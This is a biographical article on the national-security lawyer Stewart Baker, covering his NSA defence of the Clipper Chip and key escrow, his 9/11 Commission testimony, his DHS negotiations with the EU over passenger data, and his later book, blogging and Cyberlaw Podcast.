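# Stewart Baker: A Career in National Security Law and the Path to Writing About AI

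## Legal training, early practice and the encryption dispute at the NSA

Stewart Abercrombie Baker (17 July 1947 – 30 April 2026) was an American lawyer who specialised in national security, surveillance and technology. He served as general counsel, or chief lawyer, of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the US government. He later became the first policy chief of the Department of Homeland Security. Between government posts he practised at the Washington law firm Steptoe & Johnson. In his later years he also wrote about artificial intelligence, chiefly facial recognition, AI regulation and algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how an automated system's errors or decisions affect different groups. He died suddenly while jogging, aged 78.

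| Years | Education and posts |
|---|---|
| 1969 | BA, Brown University |
| 1975 | Intern clerk to Judge Shirley Hufstedler, Ninth Circuit |
| 1976 | Law degree, University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) |
| 1976–77 | Clerk to Judge Frank Coffin, First Circuit |
| 1977–78 | Clerk to Justice John Paul Stevens, US Supreme Court |
| 1979–81 | Deputy general counsel, Department of Education |
| 1981–92 | Steptoe & Johnson |
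| 1992–94 | General counsel, NSA |
| 1994–2005 | Steptoe & Johnson |
| 2004–05 | General counsel of the commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction |
| 2005–09 | Assistant secretary for policy, Department of Homeland Security |
| 2009–24 | Steptoe & Johnson; host of the Cyberlaw Podcast from 2013 |
| 2025–26 | Own practice |

### Education, clerkships and the Supreme Court

Baker's father died when he was a small child. His mother moved the family to Dearborn, Michigan, and supported them by working for the Ford Motor Company. He went to a public high school there, then to Brown, and later to law school at UCLA, where the law review published his article on the constitutional right to travel.

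Accounts differ on when Baker finished law school. Bracy's *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law, dies* dates his degree to 1975, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *Our Coblogger Stewart Baker Has Died* gives 1976. The later year fits the rest of the record better. A Department of Homeland Security biography lists him as an "intern law clerk" to Hufstedler in 1975, which suggests he was still a student, and has him starting with Coffin in 1976.

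Hufstedler left the bench to become the first Secretary of Education, and Baker worked for her again as deputy general counsel and special assistant. He was by most accounts conservative, though his early patrons were less so. "I am an anti-authoritarian, but all of my authority figures were liberals," he once told Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security site Lawfare, who repeats the line in the tribute *Remembering Lawfare Contributing Editor Stewart Baker* (Antón, Chesney and colleagues, 2026).

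As a private lawyer, Baker argued for the states before he argued for the intelligence agencies. He founded the State and Local Legal Center, which supports state and local governments in Supreme Court cases. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court adopted the approach to federalism he had argued for, holding that Congress may not order a state to take ownership of radioactive waste or to legislate on federal instructions. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had copied and re-edited an old television series whose copyright had lapsed. The Court held, as Baker had argued, that trademark law did not require the company to credit the original makers. In 2001 the Court appointed him to defend an appeals court's ruling in *Becker v. Montgomery*. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling but noted his "able representation".

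### How the Clipper Chip worked

President George H. W. Bush appointed Baker to the NSA in 1992, and he stayed on under Bill Clinton. The government was then losing control of strong encryption. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key, and by the early 1990s companies could build good encryption into ordinary phones and computers. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin quote a classified 1992 FBI report that warned of "an electronic sanctuary" for crime.

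In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced its answer, the Clipper Chip, an NSA-designed encryption chip for telephones. It relied on key escrow, a design in which third parties hold copies of the decryption keys so that the government can obtain them with legal authority. Baker later recalled Vice President Al Gore remarking that every other option required unsatisfying compromises and that this one "elegantly addresses the issue". Kalat (2019), in *Nervous System*, describes two inducements for people who feared surveillance: the cipher would be much stronger than anything on the market, and no single agency would hold the government's key. In operation the scheme went like this:

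1. The government gave each chip a serial number and its own secret 80-bit device key. It split the device key into two parts, useless separately, and deposited one with the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division and the other with the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
2. When two callers switched to secure mode, their phones agreed on a fresh session key for that call. The chips used it to scramble the conversation with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher.
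3. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the session key, locked with the device key, together with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. A further key, common to all Clipper chips, encrypted the whole field. The receiving chip tested the checksum and would not decrypt the call if the test failed.
4. An agency with a court order intercepted the call, opened the access field with the common key and read the serial number.
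5. The agency sent that number to both escrow agents, with a certificate of its legal authority. Each agent released its part of the device key. The agency joined the parts, unlocked the session key and decrypted the call.

The device key still worked after a call ended, so anyone who had assembled it could read everything that phone had sent or would send. Nothing in the chip prevented this, and only law and procedure limited the key's use. Much of the later argument was about how far anyone should rely on those limits.

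### Baker's defence

On 24 March 1994, Baker defended the chip at a conference in Chicago full of people who disliked it, rebutting seven "myths" about key escrow. In June he published an article in *Wired*, "Don't Worry Be Happy", that also rebutted seven myths. The transcript of the Chicago session, Computers, Freedom and Privacy's *Data Encryption* (1994), records his reasoning and the replies.

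Baker argued that Americans would have more privacy than before even if they all used key escrow and nothing else, which was more than the administration proposed. The government could still intercept calls under the same legal rules, but people without authority could no longer listen in. In *Wired*, as Bracy quotes it, he wrote that key escrow would only "preserve the government's current ability to conduct wiretaps". In his view, the radicals were those who wanted unreadable encryption on every network, because nobody knew how crime and terrorism would develop under its protection.

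Baker teased those who said they would trust mathematics sooner than courts or escrow agents. He said they were taking revenge for having missed Woodstock because of "too much trig homework". He found the attitude endearing but thought predators would benefit from it. His example was a Californian suspected of abusing boys, whose records the police could not read because he had used PGP, a free encryption program. Baker also thought encryption was oversold as a protection for privacy, because people mostly lose their privacy through information they hand over willingly. When a borrower tells a bank about his finances, for example, an encrypted phone line does not stop the details from soon reaching his ex-spouse's lawyer.

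An obvious objection was that no criminal would buy a phone to which the government held the key. Baker warned against overestimating criminals and told of a man in Portland, Maine, who handed a bank teller a note saying that he had no gun but knew where to get one. More seriously, he argued that within five to ten years every phone costing $75 or more might have an encrypt button that worked with every other phone in the country, giving criminals secrecy without their having to seek it out. He wanted the government to think about misuse before such a standard took hold.

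Baker also said that no one was forcing industry to adopt Clipper. It was a standard for the government's own purchases, and companies could make or buy anything else. But government money pays for the tedious work of finding the last flaws in an encryption product, and government orders bring down its price, so an official design tends to spread. The NSA makes codes for federal agencies as well as breaking foreign ones, and Baker thought it would be irresponsible for the agency to release a design that might become the country's most common encryption and defeat wiretapping. These two arguments are in tension, because Baker was telling companies that Clipper was only one option while defending it on the ground that it might become the norm.

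### The critics' replies

Trust was a recurring issue. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, pointed out that the executive branch alone controlled the escrow rules and could change them at will. Baker called this "a reasonable concern" and answered that Congress had already made unauthorised interception a felony and that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, applied regardless of the escrow rules. David Banisar of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility replied that the escrow rules were unenforceable by their own terms, because a court would not exclude the evidence if officials broke them.

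Charles Marson, a San Francisco lawyer, asked why anyone should take comfort in existing law. CBS News had reported that the special court for foreign intelligence wiretaps had received some 4,500 applications and granted every one. Baker could not vouch for the figure, but he said that agencies bring only cases they are sure of because no general counsel wants to be the first to lose. Philip Zimmermann, the author of PGP, compared this to a university that gives every student an A and says that it was a great class. The approval rate alone does not show whether the lawyers were careful or the judges compliant.

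Zimmermann made a stronger argument to the Senate in 1996. He said that voters sometimes elect very bad people and can normally remove them, but that a government that inherits a network built for surveillance could watch everyone who tries. In Chicago, Baker had dismissed this kind of worry as insurance against a government that had not come to America "in 15 years or a hundred years or two hundred years". By starting at 15 years, he conceded much of the point. Efrem Lipkin, whose parents had dealt with the House Un-American Activities Committee, told the panel that the government was exactly what Americans had historically needed protection from.

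Banisar also questioned whether police needed electronic surveillance enough to justify redesigning the telephone system. He said they conducted about 800 wiretaps a year, and that in 1992 all electronic surveillance, including hidden microphones, accounted for a couple of thousand of 14 million arrests. These figures don't measure how serious the cases were, though, and Baker was worried about phones that people would be buying a decade later.

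The first security complaint was that Skipjack was secret, so outside experts could not examine it. One questioner asked Baker whether it contained a weakness that let the NSA listen without the escrowed keys. "No," he said. The NSA declassified the cipher in 1998, and cryptographers have since published attacks on shortened versions of it but have reported no trapdoor. The flaw that Blaze found in the spring of 1994 was in the access field, not the cipher. The field's 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random fields until one passed the test. The receiving chip would accept the forged field and the call would go through with Skipjack's full protection, but investigators who opened the field would find nothing usable. The flaw left callers' secrets as safe as before but broke the guarantee Baker had stressed, that a government cipher could spread without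 shutting out the police.

Some opponents never believed that the scheme would stay voluntary. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by the Washington privacy group EPIC, cites FBI documents released under the Freedom of Information Act as proof that the Bureau thought Clipper-type encryption would have to be mandatory. The 1992 report that Jarvis and Martin quote had also favoured banning cryptography that the police could not read in real time. This evidence shows that the suspicion had a basis inside the government, but not that the White House had adopted the FBI's position or that Baker misdescribed the policy he was defending.

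US export rules treated strong cryptography as a munition, and many companies sold the weaker export version of a product at home as well because they did not want to make two. A trade association of software publishers counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market in June 1993, against 133 American ones. John Brimacombe, a European scientist in the Chicago audience, said that Europeans knew the algorithms, could build the products and would be glad of the business, and asked why the Americans were doing this to themselves. Baker replied only that he had liked the speech. Earlier in the session he had answered more fully that France, Singapore and Italy already restricted encryption, that other governments also had police forces, and that more of them would refuse to tolerate communications they could not read.

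### Why key escrow failed

The Justice Department was the only significant customer for phones containing the chip, which was defunct by 1996. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow". Jarvis and Martin instead attribute the failure to industry's fear of losing foreign markets.

They disagree partly because they are explaining different things. Clipper was one device, and the policy of key escrow outlived it by several years. In July 1996 the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys, and renamed the idea "key recovery". That October it offered to let firms export encryption with 56-bit keys, up from 40-bit, if they promised to build key recovery into later products. Eleven companies formed an alliance to work on it and more than fifty eventually joined, though their commitment was doubtful. In 1997 the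 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. By then a world market in escrowed products was out of reach. In September 1999 the White House lifted nearly all export limits on retail encryption.

A flaw published in 1994 cannot by itself explain a policy that officials were still promoting in 1997, so Jarvis and Martin have the better case on the larger question. Their evidence is limited, because they interviewed eleven of the 55 people they approached, most of the eleven had taken a side, and the interviews took place in early 2021, more than twenty years after the events. But one interviewee was Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption and called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Richard George, a former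 technical director at the NSA, disagreed and credited public anger over privacy and the court rulings against export controls.

Baker, also among the eleven, thought that privacy groups would probably have lost on their own and that Silicon Valley's money and lobbying, above all Microsoft's, made the difference. He thought a company could have answered the market objection by selling escrowed phones in Turkey, leaving the keys there and letting Turkish courts decide who got them. He said nobody explored the idea and nobody relied on the NSA for market research. The arrangement would have met the complaint about American spying, but it would have repeated the trust problem in every country that joined, including those whose courts offer little protection. Baker still defended the policy on its merits. "We were right," he told the interviewers, saying that criminals and terrorists were now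 using strong encryption and that the public was only beginning to feel the results.

### The 1996 study, a book and the phones of 2014

Herb Lin had said from the Chicago audience that Congress had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent assessment of cryptography policy. Lin directed the study, which the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, published two years later as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). It went against most of what Baker had defended. Its committee of sixteen concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government should relax export controls gradually without abolishing them. The members were cautious about key escrow and, Tech Monitor reported, opposed its immediate and aggressive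 promotion. They also found that classified information was not relevant to the policy debate, which undercut any official who asked the public to defer to secret information. CDT's *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), an advocacy group's bulletin, highlighted this finding on the day of release.

Baker, who had returned to Steptoe by then, opposed the study. Writing about Baker for Antón and colleagues in 2026, Lin called this the most consequential of their many disagreements. He described how Baker argued but not what his objections were. Baker reasoned so carefully, Lin wrote, that looking for the flaw was like searching "for a hairline fracture in polished marble". Lin would see only afterwards that Baker had framed the question so that his conclusion was nearly inevitable, and Lin could win only by rejecting that framing.

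The Chicago talk is a typical example. If the existing wiretap is accepted as the neutral starting point, key escrow seems a conservative measure that takes nothing away. Banisar had rejected that starting point. He said that telephone companies build networks so that people can talk, and the police must take a deliberate step to tap one, whereas Clipper would build a tap into every phone in advance and rely on officials not to turn it on.

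Baker also continued to work on encryption policy. He sat on the OECD's expert group on cryptography from 1995 to 1997, when the organisation turned away from key escrow, and on a presidential advisory subcommittee on encryption exports from 1998 to 2001. In 1998 he and Paul Hurst published *The Limits of Trust: Cryptography, Governments, and Electronic Commerce*, on how governments should regulate cryptography. The book covered the international side of the subject, which Baker had raised when he told the Chicago audience that America could not settle the matter alone because other states would set their own rules.

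The encrypt button arrived later than Baker had predicted, in September 2014, when Apple announced that iPhones would encrypt their contents by default. Google followed within days. At the Web Summit in Dublin that November, Baker said that this kind of encryption did more to obstruct Western intelligence than to stop Chinese or Russian surveillance, and that technology firms were picking a public fight with the NSA "because it looks good". He was still arguing the point with cryptographers in April 2016, when his podcast featured a panel on the FBI's dispute with Apple, which Baker (2016) announced with relish in *Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast*.

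Baker also warned that this approach could hurt sales. Silicon Republic reported him as saying that BlackBerry had tried it and had limited its own sales in countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates that insisted on access to communications. He had used the same argument before to answer the foreign-markets objection. It does not explain BlackBerry's decline well, since the firm was also losing customers to the iPhone and Android in countries that made no such demand. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, replied on the same stage that the days of willing cooperation with law enforcement were over and that he had "faith in the math".

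In The Irish Times' *Former NSA man pulls no punches on rights of governments*, an interview from the same week, Baker said the way to prevent abuse was to log every attempt to look at the data, so that those who gathered it would themselves have "no place to hide". When asked whether secret access for the government would also help criminals break in, he called that a "very modest additional risk", worth taking to deny the worst offenders a refuge. A group of leading cryptographers had predicted in 1997 that any such system would require "substantial sacrifices in security".

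## The Iraq weapons commission and the Department of Homeland Security

Baker, then in private practice, proposed logging officials' searches when he testified to the 9/11 Commission on 8 December 2003. He testified partly to admit a mistake. In a 1994 article, "Should Spies Be Cops?", he had defended "the wall", the rules that kept intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing information with each other. He now thought the wall had deprived the country of its best chance of stopping the hijackers.

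### Tools, rules and the 9/11 Commission

His written statement, *Testimony of Stewart Baker* (2003), concentrates on the two and a half weeks after the FBI learned, in late August 2001, that two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, had entered the United States. They were living in San Diego under their own names, and had signed rental agreements and joined a frequent-flyer program. They had also shared addresses with the men who would fly planes into the two World Trade Center towers, so finding them might have exposed much of the plot.

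Baker blamed both the FBI's tools and its rules. The agent in New York who was looking for al-Mihdhar could legally get airline, hotel and bank records but had no quick way to search them. He needed two days to learn which hotel al-Mihdhar had given as his address on arrival, and a week to find out that al-Mihdhar was not there. The agent also asked for help from the FBI's criminal investigators, who outnumbered its intelligence agents three to one, but headquarters refused on legal advice. Baker traced the refusal to a recent scandal. The court that approves national security wiretaps had barred an FBI agent for failing to disclose all his contacts with criminal investigators, and officials had become afraid of any such contact.

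He concluded that the government should stop writing rules against theoretical privacy abuses and instead give investigators fast access to private databases, using technology to prevent or catch misuse. He proposed three safeguards.

With anonymisation, two organisations could compare lists without showing them to each other. Each would run its names through a one-way hash, a function that turns a name into a string of characters and is very hard to reverse. The same name always produces the same string, so the organisations would see only the matches. Baker admitted that a misspelling would defeat the method, and he did not want to delay search tools for the sake of anonymisation. He also thought that police forces could hold a hashed list of terrorism suspects without a sympathiser learning who was on it. That was too hopeful, because anyone who can hash a name can check whether it is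 on the list.

An electronic audit would record every search, who made it, and when. "Who will guard the guards themselves?" Baker asked. "The logs will." He had the fewest reservations about this safeguard because it worked in the background and didn't block anyone's access to the data.

Rules-based access would limit what each user could see. Baker preferred a mild version. For instance, an investigator who wanted the names behind a set of bank transfers would have to enter a one-sentence reason in a pop-up window, and the system would log it.

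The transcript of the 9/11 Commission's 2003 hearing records several objections. Judith Miller, a former general counsel of the Defense Department, had worked with Baker on a task force on the same subject, but said she strongly disagreed with him about waiting for abuses. She thought the public would not trust such tools unless the government set guidelines and oversight in advance. Marc Rotenberg of the privacy group EPIC said that preventing another attack might depend more on fixing weaknesses in airline security than on expanding surveillance. Commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste said the FBI could already have hired private data companies, and asked what had stopped it from having the two men put on a no-fly list. Baker agreed that this was possible and blamed bad coordination and incompatible computers, which supported his complaint about tools but did little to support his case against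 privacy rules.

The advocacy group CDT recommended much the same technologies in its own paper, but it wanted them alongside new policies on collecting, using and keeping data, while Baker wanted them largely in place of new rules.

### The Robb-Silberman commission

In February 2004 President George W. Bush set up a commission to examine American intelligence assessments of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan, and to recommend improvements. Its chairmen were Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge. Baker became its general counsel and, according to his official Department of Homeland Security biography, headed the team that drafted its report. The nine commissioners adopted the report unanimously, so the findings are theirs, and Baker's contribution is hard to isolate.

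The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called U.S. intelligence agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 the agencies had wrongly told Congress that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had mobile factories for biological weapons and held 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. They had collected almost no good evidence, so analysts relied on Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. The analysts had underestimated him before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again.

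The commission thought this assumption was reasonable in itself, but faulted the analysts for presenting guesses as though secret evidence had confirmed them and for explaining away contrary evidence. CIA officials also failed to pass on serious doubts about "Curveball", an informant central to the biological weapons case, before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented that case to the United Nations. Yet one of the main drafters of the 2002 estimate told the commission that the estimate still deserved an "A".

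The report made 74 recommendations. Congress had just created a director of national intelligence with wide duties and unclear powers, and the commission urged Bush to back the new director against the Pentagon and the CIA. It also wanted the FBI to combine its counterterrorism and counterintelligence work in a single service coordinated by the intelligence director. This was consistent with what Baker had said about the divided FBI of 2001. The commission also told policymakers to question analysts harder about what they did not know.

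The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* complained that the commission had ignored whether Bush and his aides misrepresented the intelligence they received. The commission said in its report that it had no authority to investigate this. It did look for political pressure on the analysts, and all those who had worked on Iraqi weapons denied changing a judgment because of it. That finding answers the accusation that the administration pressured analysts, but doesn't address the magazine's complaint.

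### A policy office at Homeland Security

The Senate confirmed Baker as the first assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on 7 October 2005. The department was two years old and had a reputation for disorganisation. In his 2010 memoir, *Skating on Stilts*, Baker described his office as a startup within a startup, with borrowed staff and an uncertain budget. He hurried to get new policies adopted because he expected that once the department settled into routine, an idea's quality would matter less than whether every interested office had approved it.

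The office grew into a directorate of 250 people, responsible for policy analysis, strategic planning, international affairs and relations with law enforcement. The National Security Institute's professional biography, *Stewart Baker*, gives that figure and credits him with "successful negotiations" over travel data and a new approach to visa-free travel. Obituaries repeated much of the biography. It also says that he led the department's work on reforming immigration law, but does not mention that the reform bill failed in the Senate in 2007.

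Baker made the border his priority. Air travel had grown so much that an immigration officer had perhaps thirty seconds for each arriving passenger. He wanted the government to have information on travellers before they landed, so that officers could decide whom to question at length. This work later led him to write about facial recognition. It also brought him into a four-year-old dispute with the European Union.

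### The passenger-data dispute

In November 2001 Congress had required airlines flying to, from or through the United States to give customs officials electronic access to their passenger name records (PNR), the reservation data an airline holds on a traveller. A passport shows little more than who is on board, while PNR could run to 60 fields. According to the House of Lords European Union Committee's *The EU/US Passenger Name Record (PNR) Agreement* (2007), the data could reveal something of a passenger's history and habits. Jonathan Faull, who negotiated for the European Commission, told the committee that the records showed who people booked flights with and who they regularly sat next to.

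The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive barred companies, with some exceptions, from sending personal data to countries without an "adequate level of protection", and the EU had not recognised American law as adequate. An airline that obeyed Washington therefore risked breaking European law. Data transfers began in March 2003 under a temporary arrangement, which the European Parliament and national privacy regulators attacked.

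Baker had offered a solution while still in private practice. In a paper attached to his 2003 testimony, he and three colleagues proposed that the airlines and the US government each give hashed lists to a trusted intermediary. American officials would see a passenger's details only if the passenger appeared on both lists. They argued that hashed records would fall outside the Directive as long as the recipient could not easily identify anyone from them.

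In May 2004 the European Commission declared American protection of airline passenger data adequate in return for written undertakings from DHS, and the EU and the United States then signed an agreement. The European Parliament challenged the arrangement, and the European Court of Justice annulled it on 30 May 2006. The court held that the EU had used its internal-market powers for a matter of public security, and did not decide whether the arrangement protected privacy well enough. The two sides had until 30 September to replace the agreement.

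Baker led for the Americans, and the negotiators finished on 6 October. Their interim agreement kept the 2004 undertakings, but only "as interpreted in the light of subsequent events". The interpretation came in a side letter from Baker, which the EU received on 11 October. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Undertakings of 2004 | Baker's letter of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with other US agencies | Case by case, under strict limits | DHS would help any counterterrorism authority get data it needed for its cases, if that authority applied comparable privacy standards |
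| Keeping data | Destruction after 3.5 years if nobody had manually opened the record | The agreement would expire before any data fell due for destruction, so later talks would settle the matter |
| Frequent-flyer data | Miles flown and addresses only | Also the frequent-flyer number, and any listed item wherever it appeared in the record |
| Early access | Normally no more than 72 hours before departure | Earlier where this was likely to help against a specific threat |
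| Disease | A general exception for people's "vital interests" | The exception covered tracing people exposed to a dangerous infection |

The letter, which the committee printed as *Baker Exchange of Letters*, did not revive the idea of anonymised matching. Baker justified the wider sharing by citing a 2004 statute and a 2005 presidential order that required agencies to exchange terrorism information promptly. The Europeans had accepted this loophole two years earlier, because the undertakings had always allowed disclosure "as otherwise required by law".

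His position on keeping data was much weaker. As the House of Lords European Union Committee pointed out, the undertakings expressly said that the 3.5-year limit would outlast the agreement. The committee called Baker's reading a "blatant disregard" of that sentence, and it was right about the wording. The committee could accept that investigators might need data for longer, but not that one party could decide this alone.

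Critics also objected to how the change was made. Baker's letter stated that "with this letter" the United States had consulted the EU about the extra data. Britain's Information Commissioner, who oversees privacy law, saw this as a unilateral declaration. The House of Lords European Union Committee recorded that only one member who spoke in the European Parliament's debate on the agreement shared the negotiators' view that it was a success.

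The EU's negotiators already knew about the letter, however. Baker had faxed them drafts of both the agreement and the letter, which he, Faull and Irma Ertman of the EU presidency had all initialled. The Department of Homeland Security's internal *Summary of New PNR Arrangement* (2006) describes the letter as unilateral but "negotiated by the parties". It also told officials that they could now share data "in ways that were not possible" before. The critics were right that the letter changed the bargain, but Baker did not impose it on the EU's negotiators, who had agreed to it without the support of their parliament or privacy regulators.

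A new agreement replaced the interim one in July 2007. The United States promised to let airlines send the required fields instead of taking the data from their systems. The number of fields fell, though critics quoted in Business Travel News' *Privacy Concerns Surround PNR Deal* alleged that the negotiators had merely merged some of them. According to a working paper from IAI, an Italian research institute, the transfers did not have a durable legal basis until almost ten years after the dispute began. Baker's negotiations let the United States keep the data and use it more freely, but they did not settle the legal conflict.

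Public evidence that passenger name records stopped terrorists was thin. In May 2007 Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, gave the European Parliament eight examples of their use. Seven concerned serious crimes other than terrorism. In the eighth, inspectors in Chicago had turned away a man who later killed 132 people in a suicide bombing in Iraq. The House of Lords European Union Committee accepted that the records were valuable, partly because it had received no evidence to the contrary.

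### Visa waiver and foreign investment

Since 1986 citizens of certain friendly countries had been able to visit the United States without a visa, and by 2001 more than a million people a month were doing so. Baker planned to admit more countries in exchange for better security. A 2007 law required visa-free travellers to apply for authorisation online before they flew, and required their governments to share more information. Gus Hosein, a privacy campaigner interviewed by The Register (2007), suspected that the EU had given way on passenger data in the hope of promised visa-free travel, which he doubted would happen. But eight countries joined the visa-free programme at the end of 2008, seven of them EU members.

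Baker also represented DHS on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. His biography says that he "transformed" the department's role there and helped to drive the first rewrite of the CFIUS law and regulations in a generation. Congress passed a new law in 2007, and new regulations followed in 2008. The claim that Baker helped is fair, but the impetus came largely from a public outcry in 2006, when a company owned by the government of Dubai bought the operator of terminals at several American ports.

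### *Skating on Stilts*

Baker left office with the Bush administration in January 2009 and published *Skating on Stilts: Why We Aren't Stopping Tomorrow's Terrorism* the following year. The title compares technological progress to skating on stilts that grow a little each year, so that people move ever faster but have further to fall. Cheap jet travel, for example, enriched ordinary life but also carried the hijackers. He expected computing and biotechnology to follow the same pattern, and predicted that within ten years any competent biologist with a good laboratory would be able to make smallpox from scratch. The warning was a serious one, since in 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a related virus, from DNA bought by mail order.

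The book argues that privacy groups, business and foreign governments resist precautions until a disaster happens, and that rivalry between agencies makes the problem worse. Baker mostly blamed privacy groups, but his own examples do not always support this. When DHS asked for the register of scientists who handled dangerous germs, the Department of Health and Human Services refused, citing privacy. Some government scientists opposed a programme to stockpile medicines because it would take money from their research. In these cases officials were protecting their own interests, and privacy was at most a convenient reason.

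He had also grown harsher since 2003, when he told the 9/11 Commission that "smart, even wise, professionals" built the wall and counted himself among its defenders. In the book he wrote that civil liberties advocates stopped campaigning for the wall only "after it had killed three thousand Americans". He thus treated it as certain that a wider search would have found the two men in time and exposed the plot, which he had earlier called a real possibility. He thought he had improved border security while in office, but said that on computer and biological attacks he had "failed more often than" he succeeded.

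In *A Knowledgeable Insider Warns of the Challenges in Shaping Counterterrorism Policies*, Shenefield (2010), a former Justice Department official, found the book "enthralling, yet alarming" and its evidence impressive. He agreed that opposing new technology was a losing strategy. One of the book's central claims is that government should not put lives at risk for speculative gains in civil liberties. Shenefield called this somewhat simplistic and wrote that readers were entitled to ask how great the risk was and how speculative the gains were.

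*Former DHS policy director describes “calling the EU bluff” on PNR* (2010), published by Papers, Please!, accused Baker of "distorting both facts and law" and of leaving out human rights altogether, but highly recommended his book as a guide to the department's thinking.

To protect privacy, Baker proposed the audit log from his testimony. He opposed treating personal data as property, and he also opposed requiring legal grounds before officials could see it or restricting the purposes for which they could use it. He thought government should have the data and punish anyone who abused it. A log works well against the kind of snooping he cited, in which some officials looked up Barack Obama's passport file and others searched for records on "Joe the Plumber", an Ohio man who became briefly famous in the 2008 campaign.

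Auditing would have done less for Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer whom American officials detained at a New York airport in 2002 and sent to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. The officials had identified him correctly and knew that he was acquainted with a man under investigation, but they drew the wrong conclusion from that connection. A Canadian inquiry cleared him four years later, and the House of Lords committee cited his case as a warning that the main danger lay in misreading accurate data. An audit would have shown officials consulting his file for exactly the purpose Baker wanted to make easier.

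## Law practice, blogging and the Cyberlaw Podcast

Baker returned to Steptoe in 2009, and much of his work there drew on his government experience. He advised on cybersecurity, export controls, government procurement, travel and immigration regulation, and CFIUS, the committee on which he had represented DHS. Steptoe says the legal directory Chambers ranked him among the country's CFIUS experts from 2012 to 2023. According to an obituary republished by the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, which he had chaired, during his years at the firm he also helped lead joint work by industry and government on a 1994 law that requires telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps.

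Baker left Steptoe in 2024, according to both Bracy and that obituary. He then founded Stewart Baker Consulting PLLC and was still running a law and consulting practice in Washington in February 2026.

In 2010 Baker joined The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors and often libertarian in outlook. Its founder, Eugene Volokh, introduced him there as leaning "more towards the conservative rather than the libertarian" and expected some readers to find much to disagree with. He added that Baker knew things and "is even allowed to tell us some of what he knows". Baker also became a contributing editor of Lawfare, and broadcasters had him on as a former insider. In PBS's *Trump abruptly shakes up NSA leadership amid pressure from right-wing activist*, for example, he discussed the sudden dismissal of the NSA's two top officials in 2025.

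### The Cyberlaw Podcast

Baker started the Cyberlaw Podcast in 2013 and made 500 episodes in a little over ten years. In a typical episode, he and a panel debated the week's news in technology, security, privacy and government, and many episodes also included a long interview. Most panellists were lawyers, several of them former officials, but Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who often disagreed with Baker, was also a regular. The March archive of The Cyberlaw Podcast (2024) includes episodes with Kemba Walden, who had recently been acting national cyber director, and Lee Licata, a Justice Department official working on limits to the sale of Americans' personal data to China and Russia.

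Baker wrote many of the episode notes in the first person, and they were as opinionated as the show. In *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, a set of notes that Lawfare published, Baker (2019) mocked a government leaker for trusting the news site The Intercept to protect its source. He told listeners to expect "at least one Baker rant about political correctness". A standing disclaimer said that the speakers' views were not those of their clients, families or pets.

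Baker had promised to take stock at episode 500, which came out on 11 April 2024, and he then stopped the weekly news commentary. In the notes to *The Cyberlaw Podcast* he joked that in the podcast age "everyone is famous for fifteen people". Eleven days later he released an interview about competition with China that he had promised to Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike. He then stayed away for a year, during which he skied a marathon, trekked through Patagonia and had a heart valve repaired.

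Baker came back for episode 502 in May 2025 because he disagreed with a book by the law professor Orin Kerr. Kerr argues that courts adjust the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches whenever technology upsets the balance between police power and privacy. Baker thought Kerr neglected Congress, which often strikes that balance first. They tested the theory on preservation orders, which are requests that an internet company copy someone's account before investigators have permission to read it. Kerr thought that copying the account required a warrant. Baker replied that Congress had authorised these orders without one and that judges needed more than a vague idea of balance to overrule it. Kerr was not persuaded, and the obvious answer to Baker is that the Fourth Amendment binds Congress too. But Baker's complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss, because a judge who asks only whether a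 balance feels right can reach almost any result.

Baker also argued on the podcast that companies should be free to "hack back", or break into the computers of those who attack them. He asked why a government that could not protect companies' networks should forbid those companies to defend themselves.

### Metadata and the Ukraine whistleblower

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. Officials answered that nobody was listening to the calls and that the agency was gathering only metadata, or data about a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. Baker's best-known remark undercut that reassurance. "Metadata absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life," he said, and with enough of it "you don't really need content". Alan Rusbridger, then editor of The Guardian,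 which had published Snowden's documents, quoted him in The New York Review of Books that November.

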